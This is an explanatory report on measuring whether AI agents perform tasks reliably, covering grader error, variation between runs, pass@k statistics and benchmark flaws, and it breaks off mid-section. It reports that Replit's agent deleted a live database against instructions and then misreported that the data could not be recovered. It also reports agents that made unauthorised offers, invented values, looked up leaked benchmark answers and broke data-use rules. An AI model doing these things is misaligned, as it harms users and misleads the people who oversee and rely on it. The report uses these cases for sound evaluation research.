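# How to establish that an AI system performs a task reliably

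## What it means to say that an AI system performs a task reliably

An AI system performs a task reliably when people can count on it to succeed on repeated attempts across the range of cases the task includes. Developers, buyers and regulators mostly judge this from evaluations, in which someone gives the system a set of test tasks, decides whether it succeeded at each, and reports the share of successes. This share is easy to obtain, but people can easily take it as stronger evidence of reliability than it is.

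Engineers define reliability strictly, as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts this definition from an international standard. No finite test can show that a system will never fail, so people who test AI systems replace "without failure" with a rate, and then have to explain what it is a rate of. Agreement on how to do this is recent and partial. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

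Suppose a language model works as a customer-service agent. It can read a customer's account, look up company policy, and issue refunds or change orders through software tools. Its makers write 100 test requests and run the agent once on each, and it succeeds on 80. They then announce that the agent "reliably handles refunds".

### Three claims in one sentence

The announcement could mean that the agent can handle a refund at all (a capability claim), that it handles a certain share of refunds (an average-rate claim), or that whichever refund a customer brings, it will get it right nearly every time (a consistency claim). Customers will probably understand it as the consistency claim, but the makers' data are mostly evidence about the average rate.

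One genuine success shows that an AI system can perform a task, but is little evidence of how reliably it does so. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, gives a rule for reading the literature: a single completed attempt can be good evidence that a task is feasible, yet leave the frequency of success and the risk of rare bad outcomes almost unknown. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents that operate a computer, which may succeed once and then fail on another attempt at the same task.

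Distinguishing the average-rate claim from the consistency claim requires two more concepts, the run and the success probability. A run is one attempt by one system at one task. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same system on the same task can end differently. The success probability is the chance that the system succeeds on a given task in one run. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat it as a fixed but unknown number for each task, which an evaluator can estimate better by repeating the run.

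Two agents can both average 80 successes in 100 requests but fail in different ways. The first always succeeds on 80 of the requests and always fails on the other 20. The second has a success probability of 0.8 on every request, so its failures fall at random. Distinguishing them takes more than one pass through the requests. Over three passes, the second agent will solve about 99 of the 100 requests at least once, because its chance of failing a given request all three times is only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. It will solve only about 51 of them every time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), while the first agent will solve the same 80 on every pass.

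Real agents fall somewhere between. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, gave agents 100 workdays in simulated organisations, with other language models playing the colleagues, and ran each workday three times. These are the figures for their best agent, the model Astra 6.2 at its highest effort setting, beside the two imaginary ones:

| Agent | Success in one run | At least once in three runs | In all three runs |
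|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, fixed failures | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Imaginary, random failures | 80% | 99% | 51% |
| Astra 6.2 on CoworkerBench | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |

If Astra's failures had been purely random, with the same 0.682 probability of success on every task, the last two columns would be about 97% and 32%. If the same tasks had always failed, both would be 68%. So the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails some of the workdays, and on others the outcome depends on the run. In one of these uncertain workdays, the agent is the programming director of a TV station and must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager has approved it. It passed every check in one run and made the unauthorised offer in the other two. Someone making a capability claim would count this task as solved because the agent succeeded once, but the advertiser would not.

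Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a company can apply a targeted remedy when failures occur on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, such as sending those requests to a person, but not when the failures vary from run to run. The comment also says that an agent that gets a task right in 70% of its runs does not perform that task reliably.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" in a broader and slightly different sense. It separates reliability from capability and includes consistency between runs, stability when a request is reworded, the agent's ability to signal a likely failure, and limited harm when it does fail. On the paper's measure of consistency, an agent that fails a task every time scores as well as one that succeeds every time. This measure is useful for diagnosis,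 but saying that an agent "reliably handles refunds" implies that it succeeds, so a claim of consistency in this report also requires success.

### What a testable claim has to state

Nobody can test any of the three claims yet, because the announcement does not specify the configuration, the task population, the success criterion, the required rate or the conditions of use.

The configuration is everything that the evaluators hold fixed: the model version, the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings, the limits on time and computation, and the harness, meaning the control code around the model that lets it act as an agent. If the system's makers leave the configuration vague, they can test an expensive model with a generous step limit and then sell a cheaper version under the same claim. Even settings that seem minor can affect the results. When engineers at Anthropic, the AI company, ran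 Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for agents that write and run programs, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous computing resources.

The task population is the whole range of tasks that the claim is about. The announcement makes a claim about refunds, but the test covered customer requests in general. If 30 of the 100 requests concerned refunds, a total of 80 successes could mean that the system handled anywhere from 10 to all 30 refunds correctly. The mix within refunds matters too, and extra runs don't correct a test with the wrong mix. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on one task and 0.8 on another. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the population, the agent's overall rate is 35%. If it makes up only one quarter, the rate is 65%.

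Evaluators need to decide whether they are describing performance on the test or something larger. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Buyers care about generalised accuracy, but estimates of it are more uncertain because the evaluators might have picked other questions. The estimate also depends on how they chose the questions. CoworkerBench accepted a task only if at least one of four models had failed it at least once during construction. This makes the benchmark informative, but it also means that Astra's score of 68.2% is not its success rate on everyday office work in general, and probably understates it.

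To set the success criterion, the makers have to decide whether "handled" means that the agent told the customer about a refund or that the money moved. In a similar example from Anthropic's guidance on agent evaluation, a booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A sensible criterion for refunds would require that the right amount went to the right customer, as policy allows, with no other change to the account. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what its designers intend, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the concept to language-model benchmarks. A test can lack construct validity because either its success criterion or its set of tasks was badly chosen.

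Conditions of use cover the rest of the setting, such as which languages customers write in, whether the payment system sometimes times out, whether a person looks at the result, and how long the claim is meant to hold. They also determine whether retries count. Success in one of three attempts has some value if a customer can ask again without losing anything, but a correct second attempt is worth little if the agent has already paid the wrong person.

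With these gaps filled, the announcement might read: "In the configuration of 1 November, without human review, the agent makes the correct refund decision and no other change to the account, on the first attempt, for at least 99% of the refund requests that reach our English-language chat this quarter." This is an average-rate claim. To make it a consistency claim, the makers would add that the agent has a success probability of 99% or higher on each of at least 95% of those requests. A test could show either claim to be false.

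### How high the required rate should be

The 99% in that sentence is a choice that depends on how the system will be used, and test results can't determine it. Suppose 1,000 refund requests arrive in a day. An agent with a success rate of 80% gets about 200 wrong. If the agent only drafts replies and an employee checks each one, those errors take some time to edit, but the tool may still be worth having, as long as the employee actually checks. If the agent acts alone, they become 200 wrong payments or wrongful refusals. At 99% there would be about 10 errors a day, and at 99.9% about one.

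According to the Princeton comment to NIST, 90% accuracy may suit a tool that assists a person but be inadequate for one that replaces the person. In *New Paper*, an essay about their reliability research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% if unpredictable failures are to be tolerable. They offer this range as a judgement and do not derive it. It looks too strict for refunds that a company can reverse the next morning, but may be about right for payments that nobody can recover. The severity of failures matters as much as their number, so aviation regulators base the target on the consequences of an error, with a target of one per billion flight hours for catastrophic errors.

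Rabanser and colleagues open their paper with examples of AI systems that looked capable in internal assessments but failed after deployment. One was Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025, based on posts by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that the agent had deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Its replies wrongly stated that a rollback could not restore the data, which Lemkin recovered by hand. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

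Another was New York City's chatbot for business owners, which opened in autumn 2023. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that when two newsrooms tested it in 2024, it gave answers that would have led businesses to break the law, for instance by taking a cut of employees' tips or refusing cash. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, which amounts to shrinking the task population after launch. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, shortly after a new mayor called it "functionally unusable".

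Neither story yields a failure rate. One deleted database, out of an unknown number of sessions, is compatible with an agent that hardly ever does such a thing, just as one good demonstration is compatible with an agent that hardly ever succeeds. The Replit case bears on the required rate instead: where a single run can destroy a company's records, an average that would be excellent for a drafting tool is nowhere near enough. (It also suggests that limiting what an agent can reach may be cheaper than making it succeed more often.)

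### Samples, and the two uses of test data

The makers cannot test every future refund request, so they tested a sample of 100, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the makers drew the requests at random from the population, 80 successes in 100 give a standard 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. If they repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate. The result is consistent with an agent that fails about one request in eight or one that fails more than one in four, but not with the 99% success rate in the rewritten announcement. It provides almost no evidence about the consistency claim, because the agent handled each request only once.

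The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were drawn, but not for the many choices the developers made before they reported the number. To get an agent worth announcing, they had to explore by trying prompts, swapping models, reading the records of failed runs, and adding a better search tool. The tasks they use for this are development tasks, and exploring goes best when developers look at everything they can. Confirming means measuring the finished configuration, without changing it, on held-out tasks, which are tasks that played no part in any choice about the system.

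Using the same 100 requests both to improve the agent and to confirm its reliability weakens the confirmation. Suppose the agent fails request 37 because it misreads a date, and the makers add a line about date formats to the prompt. The agent now passes request 37, so its score on the same requests rises whether the new line helps with dates in general or only with that request. Splitting the requests avoids this problem but makes the score less precise. If the makers explore on 50 requests and confirm on the other 50, a score of 80% on the held-out half has an interval from about 67% to about 89%.

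Evaluators often don't separate the data they use to tune a system from the data they use to test it. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, ranks reporting results on data used for elicitation (adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities) among the most common and consequential mistakes. The separation isn't needed to show that a system can do a task at all. If developers try fifty prompts and find one with which an agent issues a single correct refund, they have shown that the agent can issue a refund. The search becomes a problem when they use its results to report a success rate.

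The makers' score of 80 out of 100 can therefore mislead in four ways. Some of the 80 may be misjudged successes, in which the agent announced a refund but no money moved. The makers may have done too few runs, on too few requests, to support the success rate or consistency they claim. They may have tried several configurations and reported the one that scored best. Or they may have rewritten the prompt after reading the failures, then scored the agent on the same requests again. Running the agent more often on those 100 requests would help with the shortage of runs but would not correct the other three errors.

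## Deciding which runs count as successes

The customer-service agent's score of 80 out of 100 depends on the grader, which is the test, program, model or person that decides whether each run succeeded. Every common kind of grader sometimes passes a run that failed, which raises the score, and sometimes fails a run that succeeded, which lowers it.

### How graders go wrong

Programming benchmarks mostly use unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as it should. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and change requests from open-source projects, runs the tests that came with each project's own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that is too strict. The test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name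 fails. Tests can also be too lenient. In *Veritas* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues took the correct solutions to 106 tasks in another programming benchmark, DeepSWE, and deleted one block of changes at a time. On 36 of the tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still received full marks.

When a task has a definite answer, the grader can compare the agent's answer with a reference, but a correct answer can take many forms. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In WebArena, where agents work on websites, 5 of the 23 recorded failures were successes. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations the task asked for.

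For refunds, the natural grader compares the final state of the database with the expected state. τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, mainly works this way. Zhang and colleagues tested its grader on 146 airline and banking tasks, using near-misses in which the agent skips one required step or gets one detail slightly wrong. On 33 tasks the grader accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught only about half of the near-misses on those tasks. On 24 other tasks the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed the comparison. The same problem would arise with every request that the refund agent should refuse under the policy, because an agent that never answers the customer also leaves the database unchanged.

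Evaluators often use another language model to judge free-text answers. Zhang and colleagues gave the MCP-Atlas benchmark's model judge identical input twice, with its randomness setting at zero, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) finds that model judges with similar overall accuracy can differ in the direction of their errors. A buyer therefore can't tell from a judge's accuracy alone whether the agent's score is too high or too low.

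Human experts are the usual standard for checking other graders, but they are inconsistent too. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written the fixes. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. The adjustment was large because they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already merged. Some rejections were about style, not function, so whether the tests were wrong depends on whether "success" means a fix that works or one that a project would accept.

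Audits disagree about whether graders more often accept wrong work or reject correct work. Most of the defects that Zhang and colleagues found made graders too lenient. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), 24 of 28 grader defects caused correct work to be rejected, and the benchmark's developers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the auditors searched for defects. Zhang and colleagues built wrong answers to test which ones graders would accept, whereas Dong and colleagues read only recorded failures, which cannot include false successes.

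### What grader error does to a score

If the evaluators know how often a grader makes each mistake, they can calculate the effect on the score:

observed rate = true rate × share of successes accepted + (1 − true rate) × share of failures accepted

Suppose the refund grader accepts 98% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will have a measured rate of 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.824, or 82.4%, which is 2.4 points too high. An agent with a true rate of 98% will have a measured rate of 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.964, or 96.4%, which is 1.6 points too low.

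*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true success rate at which the two mistakes cancel. It is the share of failures accepted divided by the sum of the two error rates, here 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%. The score is too high on average when the true rate is below that point, and too low when it is above.

| True success rate | Observed rate | Share of recorded failures that are really successes |
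|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.4% | 9% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 18% |
| 98% | 96.4% | 55% |
| 99% | 97.2% | 71% |
| 100% | 98.0% | 100% |

The last column rises even though the grader stays the same, because better agents have fewer real failures among their rejected runs. The grader's mistakes, which hardly matter for weak agents, can therefore account for most of the recorded failures of strong ones.

A grader's error rate has to be well below the failure rate that the claim allows. The makers want to show a success rate of 99%, which allows one failure in 100 runs. This grader wrongly fails two in 100 good runs, so even a perfect agent would score only 98% on average. It also wrongly passes one in five failed runs. This adds only 0.2 percentage points to the score when the true success rate is 99%, but some of the missed failures may be serious.

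### Correcting the score with runs checked by hand

The makers can turn the formula round to estimate the true rate from the observed one:

true rate = (observed rate − share of failures accepted) ÷ (share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted)

Lee and colleagues trace this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It is familiar from medical screening, where tests also make both kinds of mistake. To use it, people have to judge a separate sample of runs by hand and compare their verdicts with the grader's. Suppose the sample contains 50 real successes, of which the grader accepted 49 (98%), and 50 real failures, of which it accepted 10 (20%). The agent's success rate is then corrected from 80% to (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ (0.98 − 0.20), or about 77%.

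The corrected figure is less precise because it depends on the grader's error rates, which are only estimated from the sample. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In this example, the interval is about 65% to 89%, compared with 71% to 87% for the uncorrected score.

Real failures are the hardest part of the sample to collect. An agent that fails 23% of the time yields 50 failures in about 220 runs, and one that fails 1% of the time needs about 5,000. With too few failures, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates rested on three hand-checked cases, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The checking also takes skill. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the people who wrote the physics tasks had to go through the records of 168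 runs, and reviewers had to check their reports, to establish that nine runs had been wrongly marked as failures.

Evaluators can't safely reuse the error rates measured on one system for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared model judges' verdicts on two small models' answers to biology questions. One judge accepted a larger share of correct answers than of incorrect ones, but the difference was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. Correcting for the judge's mistakes involves dividing by this difference, so when it is close to zero, small errors become large ones. Using the same correction for both models here could give a confident result that ranks the wrong model higher.

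### Shortcuts and leaked answers

The formula treats the share of failed runs that the grader accepts as fixed, but an agent can raise that share by producing work that satisfies the grader without doing the task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from a faulty data service. The grader checked the format of the submission and the agent's report of its work, but never compared the records with the true ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

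Even a grader that checks the answer itself may not show whether the agent worked it out. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) traced answers back through the run records of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They flagged a run if the task required a calculation but the answer couldn't be traced to one, for instance because the agent had copied a value from the prompt or made one up. Among recorded passes, they flagged 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true counts may be higher, since an invented number written through a script looks like a calculation in the record. When they re-ran the benchmark's own graders on the saved output, between two and nine recorded passes per model failed.

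Agents can also find the reference answers. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, many of which require web browsing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, in their *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (2026), found three openings in Princeton's harness and closed them:

- The directory that the agent could read held a file with both the question and the reference answer. They removed the answer.
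- The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, which told the agent that it was taking a known test. They removed the name.
- Agents with web access often went straight to sites that host copies of the GAIA answers. They blocked the common ones.

The same audit turned up faults that had lowered the scores. Agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet, for example, because the harness lacked a software component. (Developers can also build a shortcut into the harness itself, by hard-coding patterns that only one benchmark contains.)

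Blocking websites doesn't help when a model has already seen the answers in training. This problem was one of OpenAI's two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, after releasing it in August 2024. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

The other reason was flawed tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

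A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the answer, so a rising score may partly measure how much of the benchmark the model saw in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software.

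OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because their tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass. Models had by then scored as high as 80.3%. Only roughly 70% of the tasks are sound, so those models must have passed some of the broken ones.

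### Runs left out of the count

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent works, crashes before the agent has read the request, evaluators can reasonably drop the run. For their repeated runs, Sediqin and colleagues drop those whose records show exhausted credit, a dead sandbox or no tool use, and they apply this rule to every system. The rule needs care, because an agent can cause these signs itself. It may use up its credit by repeating the same steps, or answer a customer without looking anything up.

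METR's guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities use a much wider category, "spurious" failures, which a small fix would remove and which don't reflect the model's underlying ability. These include crashes, refusals, giving up early and submitting an answer without checking it. Evaluators may fix the fault and run the task again, or count the run as a success. This suits METR's purpose of estimating what a model could do after moderate further work, because the dangerous mistake there is to miss an ability. It doesn't suit a reliability claim. If an agent gives up halfway through processing a refund, the customer doesn't get the money, even if the model might have finished with a better prompt. METR also warns that its procedure may overestimate capabilities if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious.

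The effect on a score can be large. Suppose 4 of the refund agent's 20 failures were sandbox crashes. Excluding them raises the score from 80% to 83% (80 out of 96). The makers then read the other 16 failures but don't check the 80 successes for lucky guesses. They decide that six of the failures were spurious because the agent misread a date it usually reads correctly. If they exclude those too, the score is 89% (80 out of 90). If they instead count the four crashes and six misreadings as successes, it is 90%.

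METR's guidelines set a strict standard for discounting successes. Evaluators should change and rerun a task only if there is a clear bug, or if people who try it again find it much easier than before. Anyone making a reliability claim is tempted to discount failures instead, and needs to be just as strict about those. It helps to write the exclusion rule before the first run, and to publish a second figure that counts every excluded run as a failure. Problems that also occur in real use should count. For example, if the payment system sometimes times out in real service, a timeout in the test belongs in the score.

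### Regrading after the results are in

Evaluators sometimes discover grading errors only after they have seen the scores. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in early December 2025, describes how Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% within days. Nicholas Carlini got a score of 78% by running the model in a different harness, Claude Code, and also reported errors in the grading. The benchmark's makers checked the model's answers by hand, marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth that could no longer be completed because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%.

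In some tasks the grader penalised tiny rounding differences, and in others the question allowed more than one reasonable reading. The benchmark's makers had not noticed these errors earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when it was built. This fits the arithmetic above, in which grader mistakes make up a growing share of recorded failures as agents improve.

The corrected score is still hard to compare with the others. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows both the automatic grade (77.8%) and the corrected one (95.5%) for Opus 4.5, but only the automatic grade for every other system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.2% in the same harness, and the grader may have wrongly failed some of its answers to the same tasks. The same correction should be applied to every system, so until someone regrades both models, the fair comparison is between their automatic grades, 77.8%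 and 62.2%.

Rechecking should also cover recorded successes, because rechecking only the failures can never lower a score. With the refund grader, about 2 of the 20 recorded failures are really successes, and about 5 of the 80 recorded successes are really failures. Rechecking all 100 runs would correct the score from 80% to about 77%, but rechecking only the failures would raise it to about 82%, making it less accurate.

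People or models that regrade a run should not know the original verdict or which system produced the run. *TeamBench* (2026) found that when three model judges regraded 285 runs, their agreement with one another came almost entirely from seeing the original verdict. Agreement was 0.74 when they could see it and 0.07 when they could not, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

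*GameEngineBench* (2026) describes a cleaner way to correct a grader. Its developers revised their tests and instructions after studying failures in preliminary runs of eleven configurations. They then froze the tests, had all eleven configurations attempt all 110 tasks again, and graded only the new attempts. This requires a second full round of runs, but it keeps the runs that influenced the grader out of the scores.

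When a second round is too expensive, evaluators can at least publish the scores from before and after the correction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) does this for its main result, the share of suspect programs that were actually wrong. It reports that the share fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6% as the researchers revised their rules for judging the programs, so readers can see how much the result depends on those rules. If evaluators also published the verdict on each task, other people could apply the correction to older results. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not do this for either of its SWE-bench audits, so outsiders cannot exclude the flawed tasks and recalculate past scores.

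## How much results vary between runs and under small changes

If the makers correct their grader and run the refund agent on the same 100 requests again, with the same configuration, it will probably not score exactly 80. Of the two imaginary agents that average 80%, the one that always fails the same 20 requests would score 80 again, but the one that fails at random would usually score between 72 and 88. A buyer who sees only one run can't tell whether its score is high or low for that agent.

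### Why identical runs differ

Much of the variation comes from sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs the model picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so two runs with the same input should produce identical text.

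Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, repeated runs usually aren't identical, because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Companies that host models process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions, so the same prompt can produce very slightly different probabilities when the servers are busy. This changes the model's choice only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but an agent writes so many tokens in a run that near-ties come up. Temperature 0 also isn't always available. Rabanser and colleagues had to leave reasoning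 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on their providers' default settings.

The agent's environment also changes between runs. A web page may have new content, or a tool may respond too slowly. Evaluators who access a model through a provider can't keep every condition constant, because the provider can change the software behind the model's name without telling anyone.

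### How a small difference grows

Everything an agent writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so a single different token can change the rest of the run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations on the whole benchmark ten times.

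In two runs at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B had to change a component of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Its first 93 tokens were the same both times. At the 94th, the runs diverged, with one proposing to search for the component by name and the other proposing to look at Django's source code. The first run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

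Runs commonly split early. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on programming, the median split in the simpler harness was at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th token at temperature 0.

### Success in one run, in any run and in every run

Evaluators describe repeated runs with three measures. pass@1 is the chance that one run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with a known success probability p, pass@1 is p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k is p^k.

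In practice p is unknown, and evaluators have only c successes in m runs. The standard estimates for one task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas give the share of all possible groups of k runs out of the m in which at least one run succeeded, or in which all did. For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate this for each task and take the average.

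Suppose the refund agent gets one request right in 8 of 10 runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56 ÷ 252, or 22%. The estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because any five runs include at least three successes.

Raising the observed rate to the fifth power, which gives 0.8^5, or 33%, overestimates pass^5 on average. Suppose a task has a success probability of 0.5, so that the true pass^2 is 25%, and evaluators run it twice. Squaring the observed rate gives 100% if both runs succeed (a quarter of the time), 25% if only one does (half the time), and zero if neither does, which averages to 37.5%. The formula gives 100% if both runs succeed and zero otherwise, which averages to the correct 25%.

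The formula can still be wrong about a particular task. If the agent's true success probability on that task is 0.8, then 33% is correct and 22% is too low. Over many tasks, such errors tend to cancel out, whereas the shortcut's errors are mostly in the same direction.

The shortcut is even less accurate when applied to an agent's overall score. Both imaginary agents have a pass@1 of 80%, but pass^5 is about 33% for the one with random failures and 80% for the one with fixed failures. Every other agent with that pass@1 falls between them, so the overall score alone puts only loose limits on consistency.

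pass@k suits uses where something can recognise the good attempt and the bad ones do no damage, as when a programmer generates five fixes and keeps one that passes the tests. For refunds, pass^k is closer to what the company needs to know, since five customers may turn up with the same problem and each of them gets one attempt.

### How far scores move

In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B in the harness R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% at its recommended temperature, with individual passes ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. A reported improvement of two or three points based on one pass of each system could easily be chance.

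Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation for any of the six pairs of model and harness. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. A team that chooses temperature 0 to get repeatable results may therefore test a weaker agent without making the results more repeatable.

The variation on individual tasks was larger than the overall scores suggest, because over 500 tasks the lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out. These are two of the real combinations, at their recommended temperatures, beside the two imaginary agents:

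| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, fixed failures | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Imaginary, random failures | 80% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Five runs would give mixed results on 37% of the benchmark's tasks for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2, which is the gap between the last two columns. Neither agent is close to purely random, though. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 0.344 chance of success on every task, its pass^5 would be about 0.5%, so it must solve some tasks dependably.

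All three models in this experiment have openly available weights, and newer models have since surpassed them. The pattern still persists, as Astra 6.2's mixed results on CoworkerBench show.

A team with a single job doesn't benefit from averaging over 500 tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this situation by repeatedly giving agents the same task, which was to improve a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each resulting program on a million flights that the agent had never seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. The original program scored 0.7148.

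Researchers paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings. Scores for a single pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across runs. The average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095, so chance variation in a single run mattered more than the choice of pairing. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. A larger model from the same family scored 0.0091 higher on average, but the smaller model still won 28% of single-run comparisons.

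The differences in score came from the agent, the model and the hosting service together, rather than from the scoring. The random choice of test flights accounts for an error of about 0.0005, and scores changed by about 0.0002 when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained finished programs from scratch. The experiment can't separate the three sources, because the researchers fixed the agent versions and model names but couldn't control which build of a model the service supplied or how busy it was.

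Runs differed in whether the agent followed the rules, as well as in the quality of its work. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules on how it could use the data, for instance by training on the labelled file meant for evaluation. At that rate, someone who ran a pairing three times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no violation.

### Changed wording, failing tools and altered data

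Repeating a request word for word is an easier test than real service, where customers phrase the same problem in different ways and the company keeps updating its software. Rabanser and colleagues therefore combined repeated runs with deliberate changes. The final version of their study, published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. (The researchers dropped the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.)

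The study divides reliability into four dimensions:

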